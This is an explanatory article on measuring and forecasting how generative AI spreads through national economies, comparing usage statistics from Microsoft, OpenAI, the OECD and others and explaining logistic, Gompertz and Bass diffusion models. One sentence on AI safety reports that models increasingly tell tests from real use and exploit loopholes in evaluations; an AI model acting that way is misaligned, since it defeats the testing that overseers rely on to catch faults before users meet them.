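# Forecasting how fast generative AI spreads through national economies

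## What does it mean for generative AI to spread through a country?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI brought it to the general public when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and rivals such as Google's Gemini soon followed. The same program can draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a small piece of software, so it appeals to both schoolchildren and engineers. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Researchers first studied it in products such as seed corn and television sets, and forecasters now apply the models built for those older products to AI.

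The spread of generative AI through a country can mean that many people have tried a tool, that many use it every week, that companies have built it into their operations, or that a smaller number of people rely on it for hours a day. A country's place in the rankings can depend heavily on which of these one counts.

### Adopters, active users and intensity of use

Classic diffusion models count adopters, people who have taken up a technology, and treat adoption as a step each person takes once. A household that buys its first refrigerator counts as an adopter from then on. This approach fits chatbots poorly, because someone can open a free account, use it once and never come back. Software companies therefore count active users, meaning people who used a tool within a stated period, so people who stop using it drop out of the count.

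The number of people counted as users depends on the length of the period measured. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), an active user is an adult who sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Microsoft, which regularly publishes a ranking of countries, uses a longer period. Its AI User Share is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the reporting period, which was half a year in 2025 and a quarter in 2026. Microsoft estimates the share from anonymised usage data and corrects for differences in devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

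Counting everyone who has ever tried AI gives a still larger number. Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* put that total at more than 1.2 billion people in under three years. In August 2025, ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million weekly users, according to its head, Nick Turley (quoted in Willison (2025)). The difference includes people who preferred another product, people who had stopped using AI, and people who used it less than once a week, but we can't tell from the two totals how large each group is.

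Intensity of use is how much each user uses AI, in messages, time or tasks. OpenAI measured it on a 0.1% sample of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, comparing each person's most recent 28 days with their first 28. OpenAI's software sorted the messages into 53 kinds of task. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample leaves out accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days. Because the data ended on 31 May 2026, the six-month figures cover only people who joined one company's product between mid-October and the end of November 2025. They still show that use can grow substantially without new users.

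### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve over time, starting slowly, then rising steeply, then levelling off. Suppose a group chat is set up for the thirty parents of a primary-school class. In the first week three parents join, and few of the others have heard of it. By the third week twelve have joined, each of them tells another parent about it, and there are still plenty of people to tell, so membership grows quickly. Growth then slows because few parents are left to recruit. Membership settles at twenty-seven, because two parents have no smartphone and one dislikes group chats.

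That final level is the ceiling, and it may not include everybody. Adoption grows fastest in the middle because it needs both users to spread the word and non-users to hear it. The standard equations differ mainly in how steep the curve is and where on it growth is fastest.

The number of active users can fall when the novelty wears off, even though the cumulative number of adopters can only rise. Early on, a curve heading for 30% of the population looks much like one heading for 90%, which makes the final level hard to forecast.

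### People, firms and depth of use in work

Individual use tends to spread fastest because a person needs only a phone, an internet connection, a language the software handles well and a few spare minutes, and the basic version of ChatGPT is free.

Use by firms means that the organisation itself has adopted AI, beyond individual employees using it. It pays for licences, connects the software to its own records, writes rules and changes how its staff do their jobs. Each step needs approval from someone with a budget or legal responsibility, so a firm can take a year to decide, much longer than an individual employee would.

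Depth of use at work means how many of a job's tasks AI does and how much of the finished product depends on it. It varies with the kinds of work people in a country do. Programmers, for example, can hand over much more of their day to AI than bricklayers can.

Different measures of AI use can rank countries differently. Suppose that in one country 60 of every 100 people use AI and each send five messages a week, while in another only 30 do but each send twenty. The first country would rank far ahead by share of users, even though the second sends twice as many messages per 100 people.

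Singapore is close to a real example of the gap between people and firms. It ranks second in the world by AI User Share, at more than three times the global figure. *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the country's results from Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, which surveyed people who use AI at work. Some 66% of Singapore's AI users reported producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, against 58% worldwide, which hints at deeper use. But only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on an AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26%. Employees' opinions of their managers are weak evidence of what firms do, but they show no lead for Singapore's companies in organising around AI to match the country's very large lead in individual use.

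The AI User Share is a poor measure of AI use by firms. It covers only selected websites and apps and omits AI features inside other software, such as office programs and enterprise systems (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026). An insurer whose claims software drafts every letter with AI might add little to the measured share.

Japan may be the opposite case, with a modest user share but rapid change inside one profession. It ranked 48th by user share in the first quarter of 2026, with fewer than 30% of working-age people using generative AI. Yet Microsoft found that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes than a year earlier to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The worldwide increase was 78%, which Microsoft attributes to better AI coding tools. These figures don't show that Japanese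 programmers rely on AI more than others do, because the count includes code written without AI and fast growth can start from a low base.

Programming shows the same split worldwide. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposals to merge new code into a shared project) linked to such agents on GitHub rose 28-fold, from 83,000 to 2.3 million. The world's AI User Share rose only from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

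A country can lead in making AI without leading in using it. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation but ranks it 21st in adoption. A few companies and laboratories can put a country ahead in innovation, while the user share depends on how much of the working-age population uses AI. People don't need a local laboratory to use it.

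### From November 2022 to the end of 2026

ChatGPT's growth is the simplest to trace because it is the most familiar of these products and OpenAI often announces its user numbers. In mid-2024, some twenty months after its launch, it had about 200 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. It had 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million that August and 900 million in late February 2026.

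OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still just short seven months after that target, Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. In July 2026 the company announced that it had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, CTV News reported. Growth then picked up sharply. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). By early December more than 100 million of them were paying, DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg.

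OpenAI published these round numbers about its own product, but growth varied too much for rounding to explain. ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month in the spring and early summer of 2025, about 30 million a month over the following half-year, and roughly 20 million a month between February and July 2026. It then gained about 100 million a month in the autumn. A year of slowing growth followed by a fivefold increase does not fit a smooth S-curve.

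Microsoft's worldwide estimate, which covers many products, has risen more evenly, from 15.1% of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

The product also kept changing over the same period, whereas a refrigerator bought in 1960 did much the same job as one bought in 1955. In 2025 alone, OpenAI released a much improved image generator and GPT-5, and towards the end of the year both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released models for long programming projects. Somebody who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 and returned in 2026 found a very different tool, which gives people who stopped using chatbots or never started a new reason to try them.

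### Why anyone wants a forecast

Governments have to prepare for generative AI years ahead. Microsoft names limited electricity, internet access and digital skills as barriers to AI use in poorer countries, and none of these is quick to fix. A government that expects half the country's workers to be using AI in three years will plan schools and labour law differently from one that expects a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulation: rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. If AI spreads faster, more people are exposed during the wait.

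The stakes are more immediate for firms, which must order computing capacity and hire staff before customers arrive. Even OpenAI, which presumably has the best data on ChatGPT's users, missed its target by more than half a year.

People who work on AI safety care about the number of users because some faults surface only after release, and the more people are using a system by then, the more will encounter them. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder, as models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In autumn 2026, ChatGPT was adding more than three million weekly users a day.

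The world's AI User Share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the previous quarter (Nam, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50%, and the United States was at 33%, up from 31.3%, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026).

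## How is a country's use of generative AI counted?

Microsoft bases its national figures, such as 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, on activity recorded on Windows computers rather than on surveys. It scales the result up to the whole working-age population in several steps, each relying on an assumption that holds better in some countries than in others. Organisations that count AI use in other ways get different levels and different growth rates, and the difference in growth rates is the bigger problem for forecasters.

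### From Windows computers to a national share

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that Microsoft still cites in its 2026 reports. The method starts from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. These records come from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). For each country, the researchers calculate the percentage of Windows users who visited at least one of 19 AI tools. The list includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Russia's GigaChat, but not Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance.

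Because a single visit is enough to count someone as a user, the measure does not separate occasional users from daily ones, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out. This makes it easy to misread. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) described the second-quarter figures Microsoft published in September 2026 as showing how many people use AI daily, a much stronger claim than the data support.

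The researchers leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, or about three minutes a day. The threshold counts all activity on the computer, not just AI use. Without it, people who rarely use their Windows machine would lower the figure, even if they use AI heavily on a phone. Suppose a country has 100 Windows users whose records reach Microsoft, and twenty of them fall below the threshold. One of those twenty uses a chatbot on the computer, as do 36 of the other eighty. The share is 37% if the twenty are included and 45% if they aren't. Microsoft would use 45%, which is right only if the twenty use AI at the same rate as the other eighty once their other devices are counted.

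Windows users can refuse to send these records, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where the proportion who agree is below the world average, the researchers mix the country's own figure with the world's:

adjusted share = own share × (a ÷ A) + world share × (1 − a ÷ A)

Here a is the proportion of the country's users who share data, and A is the world average. Suppose that a is four-fifths of A in the invented country, and that 20% of Windows users worldwide visit AI tools. The adjusted share is 45% × 0.8 + 20% × 0.2, or 40%. The adjustment keeps a small, unusual sample from producing an extreme estimate, but it also lowers the estimate for a country where many people use AI and few share data.

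The next step allows for people who have no computer. Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which gives the total number of such devices. They then divide that total by the working-age population. The result can exceed one, because some people own several devices, so they rescale it:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

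If the invented country has 0.65 devices per working-age person, the lowest ratio in any country is 0.05, and the 90th-percentile ratio, which only a tenth of countries exceed, is 0.95, then the device factor is 0.70. Multiplying 40% by 0.70 gives a desktop share of 28%.

The desktop-device factor in the paper's main equation reflects a country's position relative to other countries, although the equation uses it as the percentage of people with a desktop device. The country with the fewest devices per head gets 0.10 however many it has, and a country at the 90th percentile is treated as if everyone there had a computer.

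Microsoft's records come mainly from desktops, so the researchers estimate phone use. They multiply each country's desktop share by its ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, as published by the web-analytics company StatCounter. With a ratio of 0.8, the invented country's 28% desktop share implies a 22.4% mobile share.

The two shares add up to 50.4%, but that sum counts twice anyone who uses AI on both kinds of device. The researchers assume that the two habits are statistically independent, meaning that people who use AI on a mobile device are as likely as anyone else to use it on a computer. The overlap is then 28% × 22.4%, or 6.3%, and subtracting it gives an AI User Share of 44.1%.

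Independence is a convenient assumption, but Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger, since someone who likes AI on a phone is more likely to use it on a laptop too. They expect the assumption to cause a slight overestimate. In the invented country, the share would be 39.2% if half the mobile users also used AI on a computer and 28% if all of them did, so the assumption could raise the estimate by five percentage points or more.

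The more doubtful assumption is that AI use splits between phones and computers in the same way as web use in general. Misra and colleagues say this is hard to validate. The estimate will be too high for a country where people write essays with AI on a laptop and check football scores on a phone, and too low for one where most people first use AI in a phone app.

### Web traffic, company logs and surveys

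One of the main methods is to estimate website traffic. For the World Bank, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) updated a 2024 study by Liu and Wang in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, using data from Semrush, a firm that models visits to websites. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used data from a similar firm, Similarweb, in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (June 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic use their own logs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by ChatGPT messages, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses the country figures for Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. Statistical offices survey people and firms.

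| Measure | What it counts | Period | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI User Share, Microsoft | People who visited any of 19 AI tools | Half a year in 2025, a quarter in 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 |
| World Bank traffic data, Liu and colleagues | Visitors and visits to the 60 busiest AI websites | A month | Internet users |
| Chatbot traffic data, OECD | Visitors to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | A month | Everyone in the country |
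| Signals, OpenAI | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts, as a country rank | A quarter | Everyone in the country |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Use of Claude | One week in February 2026 | 100,000 working-age people |
| Eurostat household survey | People who say they used generative AI | Three months | People aged 16 to 74 |
| US Census Bureau firm survey | Firms that say they used AI | Two weeks | US firms |
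| OECD firm statistics | Firms that say they use AI | A year | Mostly firms with ten or more staff |

Liu and colleagues use monthly Semrush figures for each website and country, going back to January 2022. The figures cover the number of visitors, visits per person and minutes per visit, so the researchers can distinguish more users from heavier use. They attribute the 113% growth in ChatGPT's traffic between April 2024 and April 2025 to 42% more users and 50% more visits per user. Microsoft's share could reflect only the increase in users.

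The traffic data also have flaws. People who use a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can appear to be in the wrong country, and Liu and colleagues think this matters most in small economies. Semrush captures little of the traffic that comes through Baidu, China's main search engine. It also revises past data when it changes its algorithms, so figures for the same month can differ depending on when they were downloaded.

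The OECD team counts fewer sites because it thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are enough. In the countries it covers, people who visit another chatbot almost always visit one of these three as well. This approach is reasonable in Canada but would fail in China.

OpenAI has the most exact records of ChatGPT use but publishes the least direct country figures. It ranks countries by messages per person without releasing the message counts. The ranking covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and excludes company accounts, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and countries where the company does not operate. OpenAI (2026) warned in its first-quarter update that changes in rank show relative movement, not total usage. Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd that quarter, which would have taken only a small increase in messages per person if many countries were close together at that level.

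Even OpenAI counts users by account. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, expect somewhat more accounts than people, since one person can sign up with two email addresses. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI identifies them by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone who does this on both a phone and a laptop in the same week counts twice.

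Anthropic's index is narrower still because it covers only Claude, whose users seem to be concentrated where there are many office workers and programmers. Murugan and colleagues compared the index with an exposure score, the share of a country's employment in jobs that AI could speed up, which is 0.37 in Luxembourg and 0.14 in Burundi. Where the score is 0.10 higher, Claude use per person is about 12 times as high, while Microsoft's AI User Share is 19 percentage points higher. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of work-related Claude conversations concern programming, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. The index is useful for finding where professionals work with AI, but it is a poor guide to how many people in a country use AI.

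Of the measures here, only household surveys can count each person once, however many devices or products they use. But people misremember or misreport what they do. Surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and similar agencies also cover limited sets of countries and years, and the agencies find it hard to adjust their questions as the technology changes. This is partly why the OECD team turned to web traffic.

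Firm surveys differ mainly in what they count as AI use. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 55% a year earlier. A multinational counts in that figure even if only its marketing department uses AI. The US Census Bureau, which asks a broad sample of mostly small firms about the previous two weeks, reports far lower rates. Unless statisticians weight firms by size, a country with many tiny shops can appear to use little AI even if most of its employees work for companies that use it.

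### How far the measures disagree

Microsoft and the OECD both put Singapore near the top, but their figures show very different growth. Microsoft's share for Singapore rose from 58.6% in the first half of 2025 to 63.4% in the first quarter of 2026, while the OECD's figure rose from 36% to 63% of the population during 2025. A forecaster using Microsoft's series would conclude that Singapore was close to its ceiling, while one using the OECD's would conclude that it was in the steepest part of its S-curve.

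Even the endpoints match only by coincidence, because the OECD divides by the whole population, including toddlers and the very old. If 70 of every 100 residents are aged 15 to 64 and nobody else uses chatbots, then visitors equal to 63% of the population would make up 90% of that age group. Some of those visitors are probably duplicates, or people elsewhere whose VPN makes them appear to be in Singapore.

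Japan and Türkiye were the fastest-growing countries in the OECD's data for 2025, with generative AI usage rates that more than doubled. They are also among the fastest-growing in Microsoft's data, but with rises of 34% and 30% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The two sources roughly match on which countries are growing fast, but their growth figures differ by a factor of three or more.

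Estimates differ most for poorer countries. Misra and colleagues divided AI User Share by the percentage of people online in each of the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates. On average, 23% of internet users there used AI, slightly more than in other countries. Liu and colleagues found that in April 2025 ChatGPT reached 24% of internet users in high-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Other products can't explain the difference, since ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 most visited tools.

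The two groups of countries are not identical, but Microsoft's method is the likelier explanation. It scales up the habits of computer owners to cover people who go online by phone. Where few people own a computer, those who do tend to be richer and better educated than people who go online by phone. Semrush errs in the opposite direction because it captures only some of the use inside phone apps. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the level of use in a country where most people go online by phone.

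Sources disagree on whether the gap between richer and poorer countries is closing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that it is, because countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania had climbed its ranking. Microsoft reports that it is widening. Its share for the Global North rose from 24.7% to 27.5% between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while its share for the Global South rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. The North's share also grew faster in proportion, by 11% against 9%, so the conflict remains whether growth is measured in points or percentages. OpenAI's data count messages in one product and show only the order of countries, which can change a good deal while the distance between the top and bottom grows.

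A household survey provides a check on Microsoft's estimate for the United States. Chatterji and colleagues cite a finding by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used at least one of the 19 tools in the first half of 2025. The survey figure should be lower because it covers only one product, so either Americans overstate their use or Microsoft's method understates it.

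The market-research firm eMarketer forecasts more than twice as many generative AI users worldwide as Microsoft estimates. In *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026*, Elliott and Rawlings expect 2.39 billion people to use generative AI each month in 2026, and 3.28 billion in 2030. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter is 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64, or roughly one billion out of about 5.3 billion. eMarketer's figure is higher even though it covers a month rather than a quarter, and a shorter period should include fewer people.

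China accounts for part of the difference. Elliott and Rawlings put the number of monthly users there at 545.6 million, while Misra and colleagues estimated just over 195 million in 2025 and warned that their Chinese data were incomplete. A year's growth explains some of that gap, and users of Doubao might explain some too. A looser definition of use, such as one that includes people who read AI answers in a search engine, would also help explain it.

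Microsoft's estimate of about a billion generative AI users appears too low when compared with ChatGPT's user count. The estimate covers 19 tools in every country, including China. OpenAI announced a billion active users for ChatGPT alone in July 2026, and it does not offer ChatGPT in China. Duplicate accounts and users outside the 15 to 64 age range can explain part of the mismatch, but they would have to explain a great deal of it, because Microsoft's total also includes Chinese users and everyone who uses only Gemini or Copilot.

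The measures also grow at different rates. Microsoft's worldwide AI User Share rose by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between the end of March 2025 and July 2026. Some of the extra weekly users probably already used AI once a month and started using it weekly, which would not change a quarterly count. Others may have switched from rival products. The gap may also come from many new users who have only a phone. A method based on Windows computers would miss them, which would make the AI User Share less accurate over time.

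### Errors that would bend a fitted curve

A constant error does little harm to a forecast of timing. If Microsoft always measured half the true number of users, an S-curve fitted to its data would have half the true ceiling but would rise at the right speed and start to slow at the right date. Errors that change over time do more harm, because the fitting procedure can't separate them from changes in adoption.

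The length of the reporting period affects how many people are counted as users. Microsoft's first two readings cover half-years and the next two cover quarters. If 14% of people use AI every month and another 4% use it once in six months, at random times, a half-year reading includes all 18% but a quarterly one includes only 16%. The switch to quarters would therefore hide some real growth.

Growth estimates also depend on the date assigned to each reading. Microsoft describes the 1.5-point rise to 17.8% as happening during the first quarter of 2026, but it compares that quarter with the preceding half-year. Placing each reading at the end of its period gives growth of 0.2 points a month, then 0.5, then 0.33, which looks like a surge followed by a slowdown. Placing each reading at the middle of its period gives 0.2, then 0.33, then 0.33, with no slowdown. With only four readings, that choice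 could determine where a fitted curve starts to level off.

The first reading is even less precise about timing, because the paper's country figures, which appear to be those Microsoft labels as the first half of 2025, use data going back to late 2024. Averaging over a long period hides sudden changes. For example, Misra and colleagues put China at 15.4% in their country table, but at 20% on a three-month average after the launch of DeepSeek.

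A country's AI User Share can jump because of changes in mobile traffic that have nothing to do with AI. When a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times its region's average, the calculation replaces it with the regional average. For example, a country with a desktop share of 15% and a mobile ratio of 1.79, in a region where the average ratio is 1.0, has an AI User Share of 37.8%. If people browse slightly more on their phones and the ratio rises to 1.81, the rule cuts it to 1.0 and the share falls to 27.8%. Small changes that don't cross the threshold would also move the share, but by less.

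Regional averages make countries look more alike than they are. Misra and colleagues produced separate estimates for 111 of their 147 economies and gave the rest a regional figure, either because they had under two million people or because there was too little Windows data. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, is assigned 8.71%, exactly the same as Ghana, Mali, Niger and at least seven others. Ethiopia shares its 6.37% with Burundi and Eritrea. A forecaster who counts the eleven identical West African figures as eleven observations instead of one will be far too confident in the result.

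Dividing a usage estimate based on a regional average by a country's internet access makes the estimate worse. The result for Burundi is that 55% of connected people use AI, not far behind Singapore's 61%, because Burundi is assigned the regional average but has very few people online.

Mixing in the world average has a milder smoothing effect. When few people in a country share data, part of its measured growth comes from growth in the rest of the world. If the invented country's own share rose from 45% to 55% while the world's rose from 20% to 22%, the adjusted figure would rise from 40% to 48.4%, about a sixth less than the real increase. The figure would also shift if more or fewer users shared their data, even if nobody changed how they used AI.

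AI built into other software could make a country's AI use appear to level off while it is still growing. Microsoft's share omits this kind of use, and Liu and colleagues excluded sites such as Bing and Notion, where AI is one feature among many. Suppose 30% of a country's people use a chatbot, and then a fifth of them switch to an assistant inside their office software or phone. The measured share drops to 24%, although nobody has stopped using AI. If enough new users join at the same time, the measured share can stay flat, as it would at the top of an S-curve.

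The device factor also limits how high the AI User Share can go. In a country with few computers, the factor might be 0.2 and the mobile ratio 1.5. If every Windows user there used AI, the desktop share would be 20%, the mobile share 30% and the overlap 6%, so the AI User Share could not exceed 44% unless the factor or the ratio changed. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to that country's readings might find a ceiling of around 40% and mistake it for the limit of public interest in AI, when it mostly reflects how many people own a computer.

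## How do the classic diffusion models work?

A diffusion model is an equation that predicts how many people will adopt a technology over the next year from how many already have. Forecasters fit it by adjusting a few constants until its curve runs close to past data. The logistic, Gompertz and Bass models all produce S-curves, but growth peaks at a different fraction of the final adoption level in each, so the same early data can lead to very different forecasts of that level.

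### The logistic and Gompertz curves

In the logistic model, growth depends on how many people have already adopted and on how much room remains below the ceiling:

dN/dt = b × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the percentage of the population that has adopted the technology, dN/dt is its growth per year, K is the ceiling and b sets the speed. Take a country with a ceiling of 60% and a b of 0.8. When 6% of its people have adopted, it gains 0.8 × 6 × 0.9, or 4.3 percentage points a year. At 30% it gains 12 points a year, and at 54% it gains 4.3 again. Growth always peaks at half the ceiling, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

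Solving the equation gives the level at any time t:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−a − bt))

The constant a sets the date at which the curve takes off. Once a forecaster has chosen K, simple regression can estimate a and b, because ln(N ÷ (K − N)) equals a + bt, which is a straight line. Adoption takes about 4 ÷ b years to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, or five years in this example.

The economist Zvi Griliches made the method famous with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. Each curve reduced an area's history to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that Griliches covered 132 districts in 31 states and chose the ceilings by hand, and that his curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in every district.

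The Gompertz curve takes its name from Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary who studied human mortality. It replaces the logistic's last term with a logarithm:

dN/dt = c × N × ln(K/N)

N(t) = K × e^(−B × e^(−ct))

In the Gompertz model, the constant c sets the speed of adoption and B sets its timing. Growth peaks when N reaches K ÷ e (e ≈ 2.718), about 37% of the ceiling, so adoption rises quickly and then slows over a long tail. With the same 60% ceiling and the same top speed of 12 points a year, a country on the Gompertz curve gains 7.5 points a year when 6% have adopted, reaches its top speed at 22%, and gains only 3.1 points a year at 54%.

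The best-known example of logistic diffusion, Griliches's corn data, may not be logistic. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) notes that Dixon showed in 1980 that Gompertz functions fit the data better. Many S-shaped curves have fit scores above 90% on data that rise from near zero to a plateau, so a high score is weak evidence for any one of them.

### The Bass model

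Neither equation can explain how adoption begins, because both give zero growth when N is zero. Frank Bass solved this problem for new consumer goods in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which related the timing of a person's first purchase to the number of people who had already bought.

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The model starts from the adoption rate among those who have not:

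adoption rate = p + qF

The coefficient of innovation, p, covers influences from outside the group of users. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) gives advertising and the mass media as examples. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers word of mouth and peer pressure, which grow stronger as F rises. In the equation, everyone who has not yet adopted has the same adoption rate, p + qF, at any given moment, although descriptions of the model often divide people into innovators and imitators.

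The remaining people make up a share 1 − F, so growth is the rate multiplied by that share:

dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

To solve this, put everything containing F on one side and integrate. Since F is zero at launch, the result is:

(p + qF) ÷ (1 − F) = p × e^((p + q)t)

Rearranging for F gives the Bass curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

Multiplying F by the ceiling m gives the share of the population or the number of people who have adopted. If p is zero, the growth equation becomes the logistic, which needs a few initial users for growth to begin. If q is zero, the adoption curve is not S-shaped, because growth is fastest on the first day and slows from then on.

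The right side of the growth equation expands to p + (q − p)F − qF², which is largest when F = ½ − p/(2q). Substituting this value into the solution gives the date of the peak, t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q). With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, close to the averages that researchers have found for past products, growth peaks after ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41, or about 6.2 years, when F is 0.5 − 0.04, or 46% of the ceiling.

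| Years since launch | Share of the ceiling reached | Adoption rate among the rest, per year | Growth per year, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 33.9% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 39.9% | 1.1% |

The adoption rate never stops rising. Growth slows after year six only because fewer and fewer people remain to adopt.

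Doubling p to 0.06 brings the peak forward to 4.2 years and raises the peak adoption rate only slightly, from 11.1% to 12.7% of the ceiling a year. Doubling q to 0.76 brings the peak forward by about as much, to 4.1 years, but nearly doubles the peak rate, to 20.5%. Outside influence (p) also matters well after launch, and with the original values it accounts for about a fifth of all adoptions over the product's life.

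Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, treats the pattern as one that repeats across many products and countries. Forecasting from the middle of an S-curve is harder than what Bass did. Maier and Scherer (2026) warn in *Predicting future insurance markets* that every standard way of estimating p, q and m is unreliable early on, when there are few observations.

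Suppose AI use in a country grows fastest when 22% of its people use it. A logistic curve would put the ceiling at 44%, the Bass curve above at 48%, and a Gompertz curve at 60%. The data up to the peak in growth would look much alike in all three cases.

### Two explanations of the S-curve

One explanation for logistic growth is that people learn about a technology from each other. Griliches used the logistic because it fitted, without a theory of why it should. Edwin Mansfield supplied this one, which David (2003) sets out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. In the model, only users know what the technology can do. People meet at random, so if a share P of them are users, the chance that a meeting brings a user and a non-user together is proportional to P × (1 − P). A fixed fraction of those meetings produces a new user, so growth is also proportional to P × (1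 − P), which is the logistic equation. Economists often call this the epidemic model because it treats knowledge like an infection. The Bass model also lets people learn about the technology from outside sources.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested the idea on twelve innovations in four industries. According to Stokey, the time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they required a larger investment relative to the firms' assets. Although the theory is about information, profitability and investment size mattered because they affected how readily an informed firm would act.

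The other explanation is that people differ in what they gain. In a threshold model, everyone may know about the technology, but each person adopts it only when the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a few people would get $50 a month of value from an AI service, most would get around $10, and a few would get almost nothing. If the price falls steadily from $60 to zero, the few who gain most sign up first, then the large middle group, and finally those who gain almost nothing. Adoption follows an S-curve even if users never talk to non-users.

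David developed this approach by studying the mechanical reaper, a harvesting machine that spread among grain farmers in the American Midwest before the Civil War. The machine cost the same on any farm but saved more labour on a large one, so it paid only on farms above a break-even size. Smaller farms adopted it as machinery became cheaper relative to harvest wages and as the inventor, Cyrus McCormick, improved his 1834 design, not simply when they heard about it.

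A threshold model can produce exactly the same curve as a word-of-mouth model. In David's example, farm sizes follow a bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) with a constant γ that is larger when farms are more alike, and the break-even size falls at a steady rate λ. Adoption then follows a logistic curve with a speed of γ × λ. If γ is 2 and the break-even size falls by a third each year, λ is about 0.4 and the speed is about 0.8. A word-of-mouth model with b = 0.8 gives the same curve. Kandler and Steele likewise find that the usual adoption curve is consistent with either explanation.

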